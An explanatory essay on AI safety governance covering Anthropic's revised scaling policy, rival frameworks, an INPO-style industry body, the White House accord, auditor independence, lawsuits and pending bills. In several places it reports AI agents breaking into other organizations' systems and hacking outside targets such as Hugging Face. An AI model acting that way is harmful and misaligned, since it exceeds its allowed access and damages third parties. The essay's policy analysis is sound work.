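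Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

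In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

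The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened the exception in the next version. The biggest practical change in 2026 is therefore that Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them under certain conditions, rather than beginning with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them.

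Version 3.0 sets out those conditions for a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. In a separate clause, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has that it could adopt at similar cost, but that effort need not include a delay. By May 26 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

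These clauses suit the version of the example in which each company would pause if it were sure the other would too. They do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Other companies have similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google's 2025 framework notes that some safeguards have much less value to society if only some developers adopt them. If every company may relax its rules when another does, one careless company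 can lead all the others to relax theirs.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious. A company that publishes a report saying risks are too high but releases the model anyway will not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

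On reflection, Williams and Freund became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not honor. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and now has to publish regular risk reports that also cover some internal models. But it still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, so Williams and Freund conclude that it will "effectively be grading its own homework".

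Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from drift by comparing policy revisions with new safety information and with competitors' moves. By this test, the change looks more like drift, because Anthropic gives competition as the main reason and the new language is more permissive. However, the difficulty of measuring biological risk was real safety information, and the company explained its reasons openly, which is not typical of drift.

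Williams and Freund's most practical criticism is that a company blaming a collective action problem should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

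Companies have still paused some work without waiting for rivals, as Anthropic did in July and OpenAI in August. But both did so after their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and neither pause was long enough for a competitor to gain much. A company would find it much harder to pause for six months before any harm was visible.

### Calls for a slower pace

Company leaders have also asked for outside help to slow development together. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested early in 2026 that no company could slow development alone without regulation. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides of California, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to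 develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Basu calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that his company would delay its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, OpenAI introduced products designed to make its agents more persistent and independent.

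Companies that sincerely want to slow down together but can't do so alone would ask for a collective slowdown. Insincere companies might ask too, since the request requires no sacrifice until a slowdown happens. An agreement among the companies themselves might violate US antitrust law, which is one reason to involve the government. A company shows its sincerity better by supporting specific rules that would bind it and letting outsiders verify what it is doing. The superpowers could sign their first agreement to limit missiles in 1972 partly because satellites could count silos. Satellites can also find data centers, but they can't reveal what is being trained inside.

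### The power companies' answer after Three Mile Island

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj thinks AI companies could do more to restrain one another. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj (2026) calls the largest companies "hostages of one another" because when one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. He considers government regulation essential but wants the companies to act before an accident ruins their credibility. His model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US power companies founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

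The companies believed that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Every company with a reactor joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff also came from the nuclear navy. Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other power companies. The team watches the staff at work, compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant.

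INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so it has relied on other kinds of pressure. Chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, where those with poor grades had to sit among colleagues whose businesses they were endangering. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums. Federal law added to the owners' shared interest in safety, because after a serious accident at one plant, the owners of all the others can be required to help pay the damages.

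The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to close a plant backed up INPO's peer pressure. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure was far more effective after the shutdown. INPO told the owner's directors that the company's senior managers were at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

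Emergency shutdowns at US reactors became much rarer over the following two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

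### Whether AI companies share those conditions

AI companies share some of the conditions that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) possible. There are only a few such companies, and their AI agents have misbehaved in similar ways. A peer inspector could check whether a test network is really closed, or how quickly staff respond to an alert, without learning how a rival trains its models.

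The most important difference is that AI companies compete for the same customers. In 1979 a power company usually had a monopoly in its own territory, so it lost nothing by teaching another company to run a reactor better. An AI company's methods are very valuable to its competitors, and an accident at one company may help the others if its customers switch to them. Accidents at one AI company threaten the others only if they are bad enough, or frequent enough, for the public and governments to turn against the whole industry.

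AI companies also lack INPO's means of enforcement. No US law requires a license to run a frontier model, and AI developers have no shared liability like that of reactor owners. Foreign AI developers could stay outside an American industry group and still compete with its members, whereas a power company could not avoid the NRC by moving its reactor abroad. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like, but no frontier AI company has operated safely for long enough to serve as the standard.

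Even if these conditions were met, an AI version of INPO would have to choose between getting frank answers from companies and making its findings public. Plant managers spoke frankly to INPO partly because its reports were confidential. A public interest group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold its copies. Confidential inspections could help AI companies learn from one another, but they would not let outsiders judge whether the companies were safe.

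### The White House accord

The closest thing US companies have to a common set of rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as a one-page agreement that calls for several layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

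On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the administration's AI task force on deadlines for the accord, which previously had none. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

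Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The company also writes those standards itself, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. Still, the dates give outsiders something to check, since rivals and the White House will know if a company has no auditor on January 1.

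### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who displeases a client may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

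The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the separate effect of who paid the auditors. Checking the auditors' work may have mattered just as much, and such checks are harder in AI. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is misaligned, and neither has an instrument to settle it.

Independence also depends on access. Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee might hold back criticism, as METR sometimes did, if the company could decide what the auditor sees or whether to renew the arrangement. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators who are not funded by the developer, do not need its cooperation for access, and can publish their own findings. They warn against the system used at Boeing, where company employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal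 Aviation Administration. When the agency's own engineers objected, its managers overruled them.

Anthropic's policy sets sensible tests for outside reviewers. A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But version 3.0 of the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that outside readers could not judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met and chooses the reviewer. A separate yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

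A simple improvement would be for the companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations argued that audits must be mandatory and independent. Qualified auditors would still be scarce. When an earlier bill proposed a federally supervised market of private auditors, ARI warned that it would take years to set up. Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them, have worked there, or might want to work there.

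### Courts and Congress

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings of May and June are therefore relevant to what the company should have expected. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

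A large court judgment would make carelessness more expensive for every AI company, including those that have made no promises. But lawsuits take years and usually follow the damage. A $1 billion penalty would be less than a tenth of a percent of OpenAI's reported valuation. A catastrophe could also do more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter companies from taking the worst risks.

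Government testing is meant to come earlier. In May the Commerce Department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI has proposed requiring tests before release and having the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that under this proposal CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A shortage of staff at CAISI would therefore do little to delay releases.

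The three main bills in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its July version, which required a yearly independent audit of companies that had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

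The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. A limit that applied to every US developer would remove much of their reason to race each other.

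Hashim and colleagues' main criticism of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about ten leading models in that time. The commerce secretary would have emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but would have to use it without most of the new testing system. None of the bills could directly bind a developer that operates only abroad. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Harmonizing them would require the kind of international effort that *Pacing the Frontier* called for.

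### Would state control help?

If the government ran frontier AI development, it could remove shareholders and domestic commercial rivals, and one official could order the whole project to slow down. But the officers at Malmstrom, the engineers who waited sixteen years for safer bombs, and the officials who withheld accident records from weapon designers all worked in a system that the government owned or paid for. The military services still competed with one another, and the whole effort existed because of a foreign rival, which a national AI project would probably also have.

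The factories that made the bombs are an even closer comparison, because private contractors ran them for a government agency. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both producing weapons and judging whether production was safe. Plutonium caught fire at its Rocky Flats plant near Denver in 1957 and again, more destructively, in 1969. Congress did not create an independent board to oversee safety at the weapons plants until 1988, and the board could make recommendations but not enforce them.

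In civilian nuclear power, by contrast, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because its duties to promote and regulate the industry conflicted. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), owned no reactors, so it could close the Peach Bottom plant without stopping its own work.

Safety therefore seems to depend less on who owns the laboratory than on whether someone outside it can inspect the work and stop it. State ownership could make that harder. A government can classify its accidents and limit lawsuits against itself, and employees who speak up may be disclosing state secrets. If officials took over an AI company to stay ahead of another country, people who wanted to slow down would face national security objections as well as schedule pressure.
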